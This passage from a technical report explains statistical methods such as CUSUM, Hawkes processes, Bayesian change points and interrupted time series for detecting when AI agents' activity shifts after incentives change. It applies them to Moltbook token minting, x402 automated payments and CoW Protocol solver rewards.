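rate at time t = m + α Σ β e^(−β(t − tᵢ))

Here, m is the rate of spontaneous actions, the sum runs over all earlier actions at times tᵢ, and β sets how quickly their influence fades. The parameter α, between 0 and 1, is the average number of further actions that each action directly triggers. The long-run rate is m/(1 − α), so an agent with 20 spontaneous actions a day and an α of 0.5 averages 40 actions a day. Over long periods, the variance of the counts is four times their mean when α is 0.5 and ten times when α is 0.68.

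A Hawkes model can also distinguish between two changes that look the same in daily totals. The agent reaches 48 actions if its spontaneous actions rise from 20 to 24, or if α rises from 0.5 to 0.58. In the first case the agent starts more activity, and in the second it gets drawn into longer exchanges. A reward for replies might have the second effect. Li, Xie and colleagues (2016), in *Detecting changes in dynamic events over networks*, built tests to detect when self-excitation appears or grows stronger. On simulated and real data, including Twitter records, their method did better than two simpler ones that ignored the dependence between events.

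### Unknown rates

CUSUM requires both the old rate and the new one, and an observer usually has only an estimate of the old rate. After two weeks of observation, the standard error of the agent's average is 1.7 actions a day. If the true baseline is 42 and the observer uses 40, the average score on ordinary days rises from −0.71 to −0.34, and false alarms become more than ten times as frequent.

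The new rate is even harder to estimate, because nobody knows in advance how strongly an agent will respond to a reward. If the analyst sets μ to 1.2 and the rate rises only to 43, the average score is negative and the total keeps falling back to zero. A small enough response could therefore go undetected for a long time.

Ward and colleagues faced this problem with gamma-ray bursts, which are flashes from distant exploding stars and vary widely in brightness and length. Satellites usually detect bursts by comparing photon counts with the expected background over a set of fixed time windows, and they can miss bursts that fit none of the windows. In its first four years, the burst monitor on the Fermi satellite detected 953 bursts, 135 of them on timescales that an earlier instrument had not checked. Ward and colleagues' method, Poisson-FOCuS, calculates the CUSUM total for every possible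 size of rise at once. This is equivalent to checking windows of every length, and it takes about half the computation of the existing method. An analyst who monitors agents could use it without guessing μ. However, it detects only increases, so the analyst would need a second total to detect decreases, such as an agent posting less often because it is rewarded for length.

When the baseline itself drifts in unknown ways, the analyst has to forecast what the agent would have done without a change. *Detecting Abrupt Changes in Point Processes* (Brandenberger, Mossel and Sridhar, 2025) fits a smooth curve to the events in a short window, extends it into the next window, and compares the forecast with what happened. Suppose an agent makes 40, 44 and 56 posts in three successive windows. A forecast that assumes a constant rate gives 44 posts for the last window, an excess of 12. A forecast that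 continues the trend gives 48, an excess of 8. Following the trend avoids mistaking steady growth for a jump, but it adds noise. With purely random timing, the typical error is about 9 posts for the first forecast and 16 for the second, so neither excess would be convincing evidence of a change.

They also prove a limit on detection. If a jump is temporary and much smaller than the square root of the baseline count, even the best method will do no better than a coin flip in some cases. If the jump is much larger, their method finds it with high probability and seldom raises a false alarm. For a baseline of 40 actions a day, the square root is about 6.3, so a temporary rise of 8 actions a day is near the boundary, where the theorem is inconclusive. A lasting rise is easier to find because evidence keeps accumulating, and an incentive shift is by definition lasting.

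*Online Change Point Detection for Multivariate Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes Time Series* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also leaves the rates unspecified and allows consecutive days to resemble one another, as long as the resemblance fades quickly. Its method sets the threshold using a training period without changes, then compares recent data with everything before it. The method limits the overall probability of a false alarm, and how long it takes to detect a change depends on the size of the change. It works on events with at least two measurements each. For an agent, these could be the hour and size of each message, so the method might detect a shift to longer messages at night even if the daily count stayed at 40. The tests so far have used simulations and earthquake records.

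### Dating the change

An alarm comes with an estimate of when the change happened, but the estimate can be quite uncertain. Bayesian methods express this uncertainty as probabilities. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) tracks the probability of every possible run length, meaning the time since the last change. Each day, the run either grows by a day or resets to zero, and run lengths whose data predicted the new count well become more probable. The analyst has to specify in advance how often changes are likely to happen, and one who expects frequent changes will find more of them.

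*A Bayesian framework for change-point detection with uncertainty quantification* (2025) gives formulas for the probability of each possible date of a change when the data are Poisson counts. In the twelve-day table, suppose the analyst knows that a 20% rise began on one of those days and initially considers all twelve equally likely. Given the counts, the probability of day 4, the true date, is only about 34%, and the combined probability of days 2 to 6 is 88%. If the forum had announced one reward on day 2 and another on day 5, the analyst could not tell from these counts which announcement coincided with the change.

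An auditor who receives a finished log can analyze all of it together instead of deciding day by day. In *Multiple Change-Point Detection for Poisson Processes*, Dion-Blanc, Hawat and colleagues (2023) use exact event times to look for several changes at once. They prove that, for suitable measures of fit, the best dividing points always fall at an event or immediately before one. This leaves two candidates per event instead of infinitely many, so a computer can find the exact optimum. They also extend the method to a form of self-exciting activity.

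### Watching thousands of agents

A false alarm rate that is negligible for one agent adds up across a platform. If each of 10,000 unchanged agents sets off one false alarm per 1,000 days, the analyst gets about ten false alarms a day. Raising the threshold to 16.1 would reduce this to one per 1,000 days for the whole platform, but the detection delay in the running example would grow from nine days to about 21.

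The share of flags that are correct also depends on what share of agents have changed. Suppose 1% of the 10,000 agents have changed, and a test catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 90 changed agents and 495 unchanged ones, so only about 15% of its flags are correct. Half of its flags would be correct if it wrongly flagged only about 0.9% of the unchanged agents.

A common remedy is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported changes that are false. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, show that ordinary continuous monitoring cannot guarantee this control. Any method with a finite average wait for a false alarm will eventually raise one, even if no agent ever changes. In that case, an analyst who waits for the first alarm and reports it will report only false discoveries, however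 long the wait.

One proposal is to limit the error in proportion to the expected monitoring time. For example, an analyst who wants a false discovery rate of at most 10% and expects to monitor for 100 days would set the limit to 0.1/100, or 0.001 per day. One procedure for doing this also requires less evidence from each agent when several agents show signs of change. The agents don't have to be independent of one another, which matters when they all read the same announcement.

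An analyst who only needs to know whether a group of agents has changed can pool their evidence. Suppose twenty agents each go from 40 actions a day to 42. Detecting the rise from one agent's activity alone would take about 140 days. If the analyst knows which twenty to watch and they vary independently, adding up their scores cuts the delay to about seven days. But independence is a strong assumption. Duh and colleagues found that even unconnected Twitter accounts tended to be active at the same times. The best way to pool also depends on how many agents change. In a simulation with 100 data streams, Halme and Koivunen found that the methods that did best when few streams changed lost their advantage when many did.

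### Intruders at Los Alamos

Change-point methods are easiest to evaluate when it is known which accounts changed. Los Alamos National Laboratory published 58 days of login records from its network, which include an exercise in which a red team (testers acting as intruders) used 103 user accounts. *Changepoint detection on a graph of time series* (Hallgren, Heard and Turcotte, 2021) uses the first month of records for those accounts and for 103 others chosen at random from accounts linked to them. Two accounts were linked if both had logged in from the same computer on the same day. The data were hourly counts of each account's logins from each computer, with no record of what the user did after logging in.

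Hallgren and colleagues looked for changes in how an account spread its logins over different computers. When they treated every account separately, no setting worked well, because strict settings missed weak signs of intrusion and lenient ones flagged ordinary changes in people's work. They then let a change in one account count as evidence for changes in linked accounts, reasoning that intruders move through a network by taking over one account after another. As they strengthened this link, the average number of detected changes tended to rise for red-team accounts but not for the others. The increase tended to be larger when the method allowed linked changes to be some hours apart.

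The study reports average numbers of changes, not the share of intruders caught. Half of its accounts belonged to the red team by design, so on a real network, where intruders are rare, a far larger share of the flags would be false. Red-team accounts also had more links than the others, so the method gave them more chances to gain support from their neighbors.

An analyst could apply the idea to agents by linking accounts that share an operator or respond to the same reward. However, the analyst would have to prepare the data differently, because Hallgren and colleagues removed frequent, automated logins to focus on human activity, and a similar filter would remove many agents.

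### Reddit users after a ban

In *Behavior Change in Response to Subreddit Bans and External Events*, Thomas, Riehm and colleagues (2021) studied shocks that each affected one Reddit community on a known date. They followed people who had posted at least ten times in a year in one of eight communities that Reddit later banned, or in communities that experienced an outside event such as an election or a football team's move. They chose two control groups with similar account ages, reputation scores and numbers of posts, one from communities that the affected users also visited and the other from the general forum r/AskReddit.

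The researchers applied Adams and MacKay's method to each person's weekly number of posts and comments in each community, and recorded a change point when its probability reached 90%. In an ordinary week, fewer than 2% of users usually had a change point. Around most bans and events, the share rose more than three standard deviations above the control group's average. In most communities, however, fewer than 5% of the affected users had a change point. The highest share was 10.2%, after the ban of r/greatawakening.

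That highest figure is doubtful because the archive had no posts from r/greatawakening for the last weeks before the ban, and its change points appeared at about the time the records stopped. Some may reflect missing data rather than a change in behavior. Moltbook's deletions could mislead an analyst in the same way.

The low shares elsewhere may understate how many people changed their behavior. A person who posts ten times a year in a community posts nothing in most weeks, so even if they stop completely, the estimated probability of a change may not reach 90%. People who had posted more often were more likely to show a change point. They may have reacted more strongly, but their fuller records also made any reaction easier to detect.

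Some change points had causes other than the one under study. In the two football communities, change points also appeared at the start of the season, before the teams announced their moves. The analysis showed, in the study's words, "only that something changed".

### What an alarm establishes

If the baseline model is sound, an alarm is evidence that the process behind an agent's activity has changed and shows roughly when, but it does not identify the cause. In the running example, a reward, a new model, a revised prompt or a busier forum could each raise the agent's activity from 40 to 48 actions a day.

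Even an operator with complete access may be unable to find the cause of a change. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) tracked graded results from a deployed agent and compared them with the log of changes to its software. The main index moved in three steps. The steps in April and late July coincided with new releases, but nothing in the log explained the one in late May. A change to the configuration, the infrastructure or prompts stored outside the code repository could have affected the agent without appearing in the log. The study therefore does not attribute the unexplained movement to the agent alone.

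## Telling changed agents from new arrivals

An alarm on a platform's total volume can go off even when no agent has changed its behavior. Total volume is the number of active accounts multiplied by the average number of actions per account, and a reward can raise either one. Suppose 100 agents each make 10 posts a day, and a reward draws in 900 new accounts that each make 5. Volume rises from 1,000 posts a day to 5,500, although the original agents behave as before.

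Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so an analyst can see how much each factor contributes. If V is the volume, N the number of active accounts and r the average number of actions per account, before (0) and after (1) the reward, then

ln(V₁/V₀) = ln(N₁/N₀) + ln(r₁/r₀)

In the example, this gives 1.70 = 2.30 − 0.60. The growth in accounts (2.30) more than explains the total rise (1.70), while the average per account falls from 10 to 5.5 (−0.60). That fall is also misleading, because no agent slowed down. The newcomers are less active and lower the average.

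To find out whether agents changed, the analyst has to follow individual accounts. The change in volume then splits into three parts:

change in volume = change among accounts active in both periods + activity of arrivals − former activity of accounts that left

In this example, the change in activity splits into 0 from continuing accounts, plus 4,500 from new accounts, minus 0 from accounts that left. An incentive shift would normally appear among the continuing accounts, although an agent that stops altogether may also be responding to an incentive. The same split works for x402 payments, with wallets in place of accounts.

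Volume can also jump without any new accounts. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) reports that two Moltbook accounts published 7,179 posts in two spam campaigns on 31 January 2026, including 4,999 in a single minute. Chen and colleagues recorded 38,732 posts for that day, so the two accounts may have written almost a fifth of them. The decomposition would correctly attribute this surge to actions per account. But 10a Labs thinks a single person was probably posting through a program, in which case no agent changed its behavior.

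### Token minting on Moltbook

The largest surge of posts on Moltbook came from a reward that outside developers introduced. Their protocol, MBC-20, lets agents create and claim cryptocurrency tokens through forum posts, and is adapted from a Bitcoin standard called BRC-20. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (Ayan, 2026) describes how agents claim, or "mint", tokens. An agent posts a line of machine-readable text that names the protocol, the operation, the token and the amount, such as 100 units of a token called CLAW. A program outside Moltbook reads the post and credits the account. If the account's operator links a cryptocurrency wallet, the agent can then claim the tokens on the blockchain Base. The code repository (floflo777, *MBC-20*) also includes a marketplace for trading the tokens against other cryptocurrencies. A minting post could therefore be worth money even if nobody on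 the forum read it.

Daily volume peaked on 9 February at 371,221 posts, about 96% of them minting posts or other token operations. That day, 73,750 accounts posted for the first time, or 43% of all accounts that posted in Ayan's 61-day record. Even at one post each, these new accounts wrote about a fifth of the day's posts, and they probably wrote much more. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that accounts joining in the week after 8 February averaged 3.57 posts on their first day. At that rate, the new accounts would have written about 263,000 posts, or 71% of the total. Accounts that had posted before would have written the other 108,000, but some of them had probably joined only days earlier to mint. Minting had already begun by 5 February, when the data in *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) end. *Agents in the Wild* reports 2,411 copies of a single minting text.

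*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 356,389 minting posts on 9 February, almost the same as Ayan's 356,484 token operations. It combines ten public datasets, some of which may overlap with Ayan's, so the two counts may not be independent. However, that day accounts for about 60% of all minting posts in *MoltNet*'s record, which ends in February, but only about 26% of token operations in Ayan's, which runs a month longer and probably has better coverage. Chen and colleagues counted 57,113 posts that day, less than a sixth of Ayan's figure, perhaps partly because they downloaded their data before the day was over.

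Few accounts moved from conversation to minting. Over the 61 days, 63.7% of accounts posted only token operations, 32.7% posted only conversation, and 3.7% did both. Among the accounts that did both and had usable timestamps, 58% minted first. The remaining 2,580 accounts, about 1.5% of the total, started with conversation and minted later, as an existing agent would if it began minting for the reward. The true number could be somewhat higher, because an account that had only written comments before it minted would count as posting only token operations.

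Ayan also compared the first and second halves of each account's activity for 2,436 accounts that minted tokens, conversed, and were active for at least a week. Conversation's share of activity rose in 59.1% of these accounts and fell in 19.0%. The agents may have lost interest as the tokens became less rewarding, or their operators may have given them new instructions, and Ayan's data cannot show which. Part of the result also comes from how the accounts were selected. An account that minted first is included only if it later conversed, so the many accounts that only minted are missing.

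### What message length can show

An observer with only activity metadata could have seen the size of the surge in daily counts and, from first-seen dates, that new accounts were behind much of it. Message length would also have shown that the posts were unusual, since the median token operation was 78 characters long and the median conversational post was 630. The overall median of 107 characters describes neither group well. Only 8.2% of token operations received any comment, compared with 61.3% of conversational posts. The observer could reasonably conclude that tens of thousands of new accounts had started to publish short, similar messages that other accounts mostly ignored.

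Ordinary spam fits the same description. The slogan in the larger of the two January campaigns is about 70 characters long, close to the median for token operations, but it promoted an exchange of karma, not tokens. The cause of the minting posts was clear from their content, because each post names the token it claims. Ayan and Feng et al. both separated minting from conversation by searching for this text. Deep-C's *Moltbook Spam Filter*, a user-made tool, does use length, but it flags posts under 150 characters only if they also contain minting keywords.

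Post length is more informative when an analyst compares an account with its own past. If an account's typical post shrinks from 600 characters to 80, the account is doing something different, even if it posts as often as before. A platform-wide median can also change because different accounts are posting. Chen and colleagues found that the median post grew from 486 characters in Moltbook's first eleven days to 678 in the next three, after the site had deleted the spam. They suggest that casual participants left and more committed ones stayed, which would raise the median even if nobody wrote longer posts.

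### Following the accounts that were there first

No published study appears to have followed the accounts that were active before minting began and measured how much they changed. The necessary data are public. Ayan released a dataset that includes the minting posts, and De Marzo, Marin and Garcia maintain one that they update continuously. An analyst could proceed as follows:

1. Find the earliest minting post, and select the accounts that had posted at least five times before it.
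2. Count each account's posts per day before and after that date, including days with no posts.
3. Split the change in total volume into the three parts described above.
4. Compare each account's change with its ordinary day-to-day variation, and check whether its typical message length changed.
5. Search the later posts for the minting text to see how many of the accounts that changed had taken up the reward.

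The analyst needs only the starting date and the metadata for the first four steps. The fifth step would show how well the metadata identified the accounts that responded.

Minting was under way by 5 February, so the baseline is at most about nine days long and includes the shutdown. The fixed test in the earlier example needed about 49 days to detect a 20% rise in strongly overdispersed counts, so only very large changes in single accounts would be detectable here. Many accounts have no usable baseline, since the median account in Ayan's record posted three times and 28.7% posted only once.

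### Accounts that stop

Most Moltbook accounts were active only briefly. Of the 53,809 accounts with at least five actions in Zerhoudi and colleagues' 40-day record, 92.7% had stopped acting more than two days before it ended. In *Let There Be Claws*, Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) found a median of 2.48 minutes between an account's first and last visible actions. Their data end on 8 February, so some of those accounts may have resumed activity later.

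Studying only the accounts that remain after this turnover can produce survivorship bias. Suppose half the accounts in a group each make 15 posts a day and the other half each make 5, for an average of 10. If the less active half leaves, the average rises to 15 although no account has changed its behavior. Counting departed accounts as zeros avoids this error, but the group's average can then fall over time even if a reward makes the remaining agents more active. The analyst therefore needs to estimate how quickly the average would have fallen without the reward, perhaps from accounts that joined earlier, measured at the same age.

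Chen and colleagues' figures show that departures can account for most of a decline in posting. Excluding spam, Moltbook had about 16,750 posts a day in its first eleven days and 3,250 a day in the week from 10 February. The number of authors fell from 32,644 to 6,926. By the logarithmic formula, the loss of authors explains about 95% of the decline, and the daily average per author hardly changed. The 95% figure somewhat overstates the role of departures, because the first period was longer and so picked up more occasional authors. Some of the later authors may also have been new, so the stable average doesn't show that the same accounts carried on as before.

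A change in who arrives can also look like a change in how new agents behave. On 8 February, Moltbook limited accounts in their first 24 hours to three posts and 20 comments. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that the average number of first-day actions then fell from 32.91 to 3.96, and they attribute the fall to the new limits. Nearly all of the fall was in comments. But the number of new accounts rose from 24,478 to 68,629 at the same time, as minting increased sharply, and an account created to mint has little reason to comment. If ordinary arrivals had stayed at 24,478 and the rest had only minted, the average number of first-day comments would have fallen from about 29 to 10 without any limit. The actual average was about 0.4, so the change in the mix of accounts could explain around two-thirds of the fall.

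### Replacement accounts and shared operators

An operator can also retire one account and continue under another name. If an agent made 10 posts a day under its old name and makes 30 under its new one, the three-part split records a loss of 10 from departures, a gain of 30 from arrivals and no change among continuing accounts, although the same agent has tripled its output. An analyst could look for a new account that appears soon after an old one stops and has similar posting hours, intervals and message lengths, but during a surge there are too many candidates. On 9 February, an average of 51 accounts a minute posted for the first time.

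Operators can also run many accounts, and they have a reason to when each post earns a reward but each account is limited. An investigation by the security firm Wiz, which De Marzo, Marin and Garcia cite, found that about 17,000 people controlled Moltbook's 1.5 million registered accounts, an average of 88 each. If that average held for the accounts that first posted on 9 February, about 840 people controlled them. The real distribution is probably very uneven, but the surge may still reflect far fewer independent decisions than accounts. A statistical test that treats every account as independent would then greatly overstate the evidence.

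Zhang and colleagues looked for accounts with a common operator and found at least one sign of coordination in 13.7% of accounts. The signs were duplicate text, numbered names, replies to an account's own posts, and similar timing. To compare timing, they divided the number of ten-minute periods in which both accounts were active by the number in which at least one was. The ratio exceeded 0.5 for 160 pairs of accounts, and in the closest pair both accounts were active in 61 of 64 periods. Some of these pairs may be agents whose heartbeats happen to coincide.

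Ownership records provide more direct evidence. *MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) publishes a dataset that links Moltbook accounts to their owners' X accounts and records when each account was first and last seen. But many agents have no listed owner. Feng and colleagues found an owner's X account for only 35.3% of the agents in their dataset.

Cryptocurrency projects have the same problem with airdrops, in which they give free tokens to their users. *AI-powered Fraud Detection in Decentralized Finance* (2023) reports that nearly 48% of the tokens in Arbitrum's airdrop went to entities with multiple accounts. Analysts can detect such groups from the public ledger without any message content. *Fighting Sybils in Airdrops* (2022) describes two typical patterns. In one, a central wallet funds all the accounts directly. In the other, it funds the first account, which performs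 the required actions and passes the remaining money to the next. Minting accounts on Moltbook also appear on a public ledger if they link a wallet to claim their tokens, so an analyst could look for the same patterns there.

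## Testing whether activity breaks on the date an incentive changed

An observer who knows when a reward or fee took effect can measure how much activity jumped on that date instead of searching for a change point. This tests the incentive more directly than an alarm does, because a rise that began a week earlier would be evidence against the incentive as the cause. The usual method, interrupted time series analysis, fits one trend to the activity before the date and another to the activity after it, then compares the second trend with a continuation of the first. The continued trend is the counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened had the incentive not changed.

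### Fitting a trend on each side of the date

The standard equation, which *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies* applies to 190 published data series, is

Yₜ = β₀ + β₁t + β₂Dₜ + β₃(t − T)Dₜ + εₜ

Yₜ is the activity on day t, and T is the day the incentive changed. Dₜ is 0 before T and 1 from T onward. The other terms are:

- β₀, the level of activity at the start of the record
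- β₁, the daily trend before the change
- β₂, the jump on the day of the change
- β₃, the change in the daily trend afterwards
- εₜ, the day's deviation from the fitted line

Suppose an agent starts at 34 actions a day, and this number grows by 0.2 each day. On day 30 a reward is introduced, activity jumps by 8 actions, and the daily growth rises from 0.2 to 0.5. On day 40 the agent takes 53 actions, compared with 42 under the old trend, so the estimated effect is 11 actions. Comparing average activity in the 30 days before the reward with the 30 days after it would show a rise of about 18 actions a day, but 6 of those come from growth that was already under way.

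The last term counts days from T, so β₂ measures the jump at T. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, count from the start of the record instead. This gives the same fitted values, but β₂ then measures the gap between the before and after lines when both are extended to day 0, a month before the reward. In this example β₂ would be −1, and an analyst who read it as the jump would wrongly conclude that activity had dipped.

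The tutorial by Lopez Bernal and colleagues uses Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which took effect on 10 January 2005. Hospital admissions for acute coronary events were 11% lower after the ban than expected from the earlier trend. The model allowed for a sudden drop but no change in slope, because earlier research suggested that the short-term effects of smoke on the heart disappear quickly. The tutorial advises choosing the expected shape of the change in advance, because an analyst who tries several and keeps the best fit is more likely to mistake chance for an effect. For an agent, the choice depends on how it learns of the reward. An agent that reads the forum's rules every half hour could respond the same day, while one whose operator has to notice an announcement and rewrite a prompt might take a week.

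Regression discontinuity in time uses the same equation but only a short window around the date, such as 21 days on each side. A straight trend is more plausible over a short window, but the estimate is less precise. For an agent that takes 40 actions a day at purely random times, a window of 21 days on each side gives the jump a standard error of about 3.9 actions a day. That is twice the standard error of a plain comparison of averages, because the analyst also has to estimate two slopes. The test would have an 80% chance of detecting a jump of 11 actions a day. If the daily counts are overdispersed, with a variance ten times the mean, the same chance of detection requires a jump of about 35 actions a day, which would almost double the agent's activity. Using 90 days on each side would roughly halve the standard error and the detectable jumps, but the analyst would have to assume that both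 trends stayed straight for three months.

### What the estimate assumes

The jump measures the effect of the incentive only if nothing else that affects activity changed at about the same time. In the Italian example, hospitals had been gradually adopting a new blood test for heart damage, which could have changed the number of diagnoses. A change in record-keeping can also change the count. If a forum starts deleting spam on the day it starts paying for posts, the number of posts on record may fall even though agents are posting more.

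The method also assumes that nobody acted on the incentive before it began. Suppose an agent makes 100 payments a day and its operator learns that a fee will start next month. To avoid the fee, the operator moves 20 payments a day from next month to this month, so the agent makes 120 a day this month and 80 the next. The estimated drop is 40 a day, although the total number of payments is the same. If the operator instead starts to wind the agent down as soon as the fee is announced, the estimated drop is too small because much of the response comes before the fee starts.

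Finally, the standard error has to allow for correlation between days. Ordinary regression assumes days are independent, but one busy day often follows another. If the correlation is 0.5 between consecutive days and halves with each additional day of separation, 30 days contain about as much information about an average as 10 independent days. Newey–West standard errors, a common correction, account for the estimated correlation between each day's deviation and those of preceding days, up to a chosen number of days.

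### Placebo dates

Even with corrected standard errors, a jump can look far more convincing than it is. A placebo test checks for this by estimating the jump at many dates when the incentive did not change. If k of m placebo dates give a jump at least as large as the one at the real date, the p-value is (1 + k)/(1 + m).

A change in the rewards of automated traders shows how much the two methods can differ. CoW Protocol is a cryptocurrency exchange where users state the trade they want and programs called solvers compete to carry it out. On 8 December 2025, the exchange replaced a fixed cap on solvers' rewards with a cap that rises with the revenue from the trade, and introduced a fee of about 0.02% on volume. *Incentives and Market Structure in Intent-Based Exchanges* (Zhang, 2026) used 395 days of trading volumes to test whether business became more concentrated. It measured concentration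 as the sum of the solvers' squared market shares, which is 1 if a single solver handles everything. This sum averaged 0.176 before the reform and jumped by an estimated 0.055.

The p-value for this jump was 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ with Newey–West errors but about 0.05 with placebo dates. The Newey–West correction allowed for correlation over 14 days, but market shares can drift for months, and in a drifting series there are many dates where lines fitted before and after don't meet. Zhang treats the placebo result as the credible one. A separate search that did not use the reform date found the largest break in the series on 12 December, four days after the reform.

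Most of the jump came from one solver, and excluding it lowered the estimate from 0.055 to 0.004. The data therefore do not show that solvers in general took more or less business in response to the new reward. Zhang found a firmer result by dividing orders into four sizes. Concentration fell by 0.086 for the smallest orders and by 0.052 for the next group, then rose by 0.025 and 0.085 for the two largest. A reward tied to revenue should affect large orders most, and the same ranking appeared when Zhang left out the leading solver. But four groups can be ranked in only 24 ways, so even a perfect ranking has a p-value of 1/24, or 0.042.

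Checking whether the effect reverses when the incentive is withdrawn also strengthens the test. On 3 February 2026, CoW cut its fee on pairs of tokens with closely linked prices, which reduced the revenue behind the rewards for those trades. Concentration in large orders of these pairs then fell by an estimated 0.042 relative to other trades, as the reward explanation predicts. But the placebo p-value was 0.30, so a change of this size was not unusual.

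Placebo dates can also undermine an explanation that seems obvious. *Coupled-NeuralHP* (2026) tested each month of 2022 for a break in the relationship between AI innovation and the public's response to it. Four of the months contained a milestone, such as the release of an image generator or the launch of ChatGPT. The strongest break was in February, which had no milestone, and the month of ChatGPT's launch ranked eleventh. Each test compared the twelve months before a date with the twelve after it, so neighboring months used nearly the same data and the method was unlikely to identify the right month. Even so, testing the other months showed that the result for ChatGPT's launch was ordinary, which testing that month alone could not have shown.

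### What the x402 census counted

Ling and colleagues ran break tests on a much larger record of automated payments, a 280-day census of x402 from about mid-September 2025 to late June 2026. It contains 136,708,672 payments worth $44.1 million, an average of about 32 cents each.

The intermediary that settles an x402 payment, called a facilitator, usually submits it to the blockchain and covers the transaction cost. Because the submitting address is then not the payer's, Ling and colleagues had to recover the payer from the signed payment. The transfer also leaves a standard event on the ledger, but other applications produce the same event. All transfers with this event totaled $772 million during the period. The census keeps only those submitted by 129 addresses belonging to 30 known x402 facilitators. Two separately maintained lists agreed on 29 of the 30, and the other handled less than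 0.01% of the payments.

Ling and colleagues then sorted the payments by what the ledger shows about the money's path.

| Tier | What the ledger shows | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | A wallet paid itself, or the money never left a closed group of wallets | 21.20% | 54.08% |
| Internal | Payer and recipient belong to a cluster linked by its funding | 63.78% | 16.82% |
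| Unattributed | The recipient is outside any cluster the study could identify | 15.02% | 29.09% |

Self-payments make up nearly all of the fictitious tier. The largest cluster in the internal tier belongs to an operator called lnpay. One funding wallet sent $40 or $50 to each of 337 other wallets, which made 31.6 million payments to a single recipient. That recipient returned 98% of the money to the funding wallet. The remaining 2% left the cluster, so the payments count as internal rather than fictitious.

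Wallets could also share a source of funds because their owners used the same exchange. Ling and colleagues therefore excluded exchanges and other widely used addresses, and linked wallets only if their funder dealt almost exclusively with one operator's wallets. They also looked for a second sign of common control, such as money returning to the funder or most of the wallets starting on the same day. Counting only clusters with such a sign reduces the combined share of the first two tiers from 84.98% to 72.38%. Their payments also vary little by time of day, which suggests common control too.

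Some of the $12.8 million in the unattributed tier may not be genuine commerce. Only $187,861 of it went to services in the public catalog of x402 sellers, and the rest may include private services, ordinary transfers and clusters that left no visible link. Conversely, the internal tier could contain payments that correspond to real business off the blockchain. Ling and colleagues therefore give only a range for the genuine economy, from $187,861 to $20.3 million.

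### The six largest breaks

Ling and colleagues used two methods to look for breaks in the daily number of payments. The first fits one model to the whole record and allows the level and trend to change at several dates, with Newey–West standard errors and a correction for multiple testing. The second is a regression discontinuity in time that uses 21 days on each side of a date. The six largest changes they report are listed below.

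| Date | Change in payments per day | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 25 October 2025 | +1,460,132 | People began minting a token called PING through x402 payments |
| 13 November 2025 | +1,958,337 | Three wallets began paying themselves |
| 28 November 2025 | −1,791,905 | The same three wallets stopped |
| 8 December 2025 | +646,615 | Payments to lnpay and another operator, t54, increased |
| 1 January 2026 | −683,998 | Coinbase began charging a fee for settling payments |
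| 9 June 2026 | +395,309 | A single wallet began paying a single recipient |

Two of the six breaks coincide with dated changes in incentives. The token launch in October rewarded payments, and the January fee made them more expensive. Individual operators caused the other four breaks.

To judge the size of the jumps, Ling and colleagues repeated the second method at 159 placebo dates, each at least 14 days from any known event. The largest jumps stood out clearly. But with 159 placebos, no p-value can be smaller than 1/160, or about 0.006, no matter how large the jump is. Even if the real date had no special effect, it would have the largest of the 160 jumps with a probability of 1 in 160. An analyst who tests six dates should also expect more false positives, and a simple correction multiplies the smallest possible p-value by six, to 0.0375.

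Even 1/160 overstates the evidence, because placebo dates one day apart share nearly all the days in their windows and so are far from independent. A 280-day record fits only six non-overlapping 42-day windows.

The placebo dates also came from quieter times. Consecutive events among the first five in the table are at most 24 days apart, so no day between them is at least 14 days from both neighbors, and every placebo date must fall before mid-October or after mid-January. Traffic averaged about 145,500 payments a day from January to June and could not drop by 684,000 from that level. That alone would have made the January break larger than almost any placebo. Comparing percentage changes would be fairer and would change the ranking. Traffic averaged about 92,000 payments a day from February to June, so the 9 June movement between one payer and one recipient raised total traffic to more than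 five times that average.

The breaks still show that something changed. Three wallets made 27 million payments in two weeks and then stopped, which is clear without a significance test. The tests matter more for the October launch and the January fee, where the question is whether the incentive caused the change.

### The token launch in October 2025

PING was the first token people could mint with an x402 payment. A payment of about $1 bought 5,000 tokens, which were soon worth about 18 times as much, according to BlockBeats (2025), a cryptocurrency news outlet. The reward was large, immediate and tied directly to the activity that the census counts. Trust Wallet's *what is x402 and ping*, a vendor's guide that Ling and colleagues cite for the launch, describes the minting as the first major wave of activity on the protocol.

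A BlockBeats article from 24 October reports that PING had launched the day before. The break in the census came two days after the launch. A short delay is plausible, because most buyers would have come only after hearing about the profits. But allowing for delays makes chance matches more likely. If a timeline lists ten notable events in 280 days, a break on a random day has about a 4% chance of falling on one of them, and up to an 18% chance of falling within two days of one.

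The estimate is also too large to describe a lasting rise that began on 25 October. A rise of 1.46 million payments a day would have produced more than 10 million in the last week of October, but subtracting the later months from the total leaves only about 4.1 million for the whole period before November. The much busier days of November may have pulled the fitted line upward, a distortion that Ling and colleagues say can affect their whole-record method. The date of the October break is safer to rely on than its size.

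Every PING mint was itself an x402 payment, so the evidence for PING as a cause goes beyond timing. An analyst could count the payments to the minting address to see how much of the rise they explain. That count would not show whether any existing agent changed its behavior. October had more distinct payers than any of the following three months, which suggests that the reward mostly attracted newcomers.

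### The fee in January 2026

Coinbase settled x402 payments for free until the end of 2025. From 1 January 2026, it charged $0.001 for each payment after the first 1,000 in a month, according to Coinbase's *Changelog* (2026). The fee applied only to payments that Coinbase's facilitator settled, but these made up 64% of the census.

A fee of $0.001 is small relative to an average payment of 32 cents, but it greatly increases the cost of manufacturing payments. The lnpay cluster's 31.6 million payments used up only $6,917 because the rest of the money went back to the funding wallet. With the fee, the same payments would have cost about $31,600 in fees alone. An operator seeking a high transaction count would have had good reason to stop, and the number of payments fell sharply on the day the fee began.

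However, Coinbase announced the fee on 1 December, a month in advance, so the assumption that nobody anticipated it is doubtful. A week after the announcement, payments rose by 646,615 a day, the largest rise in December and close to the fall of 683,998 on 1 January. Operators may have rushed to complete payments while they were still free, in which case part of the January fall was the end of the rush. The daily totals fit this explanation, but they fit equally well with a campaign that operators had planned long before.

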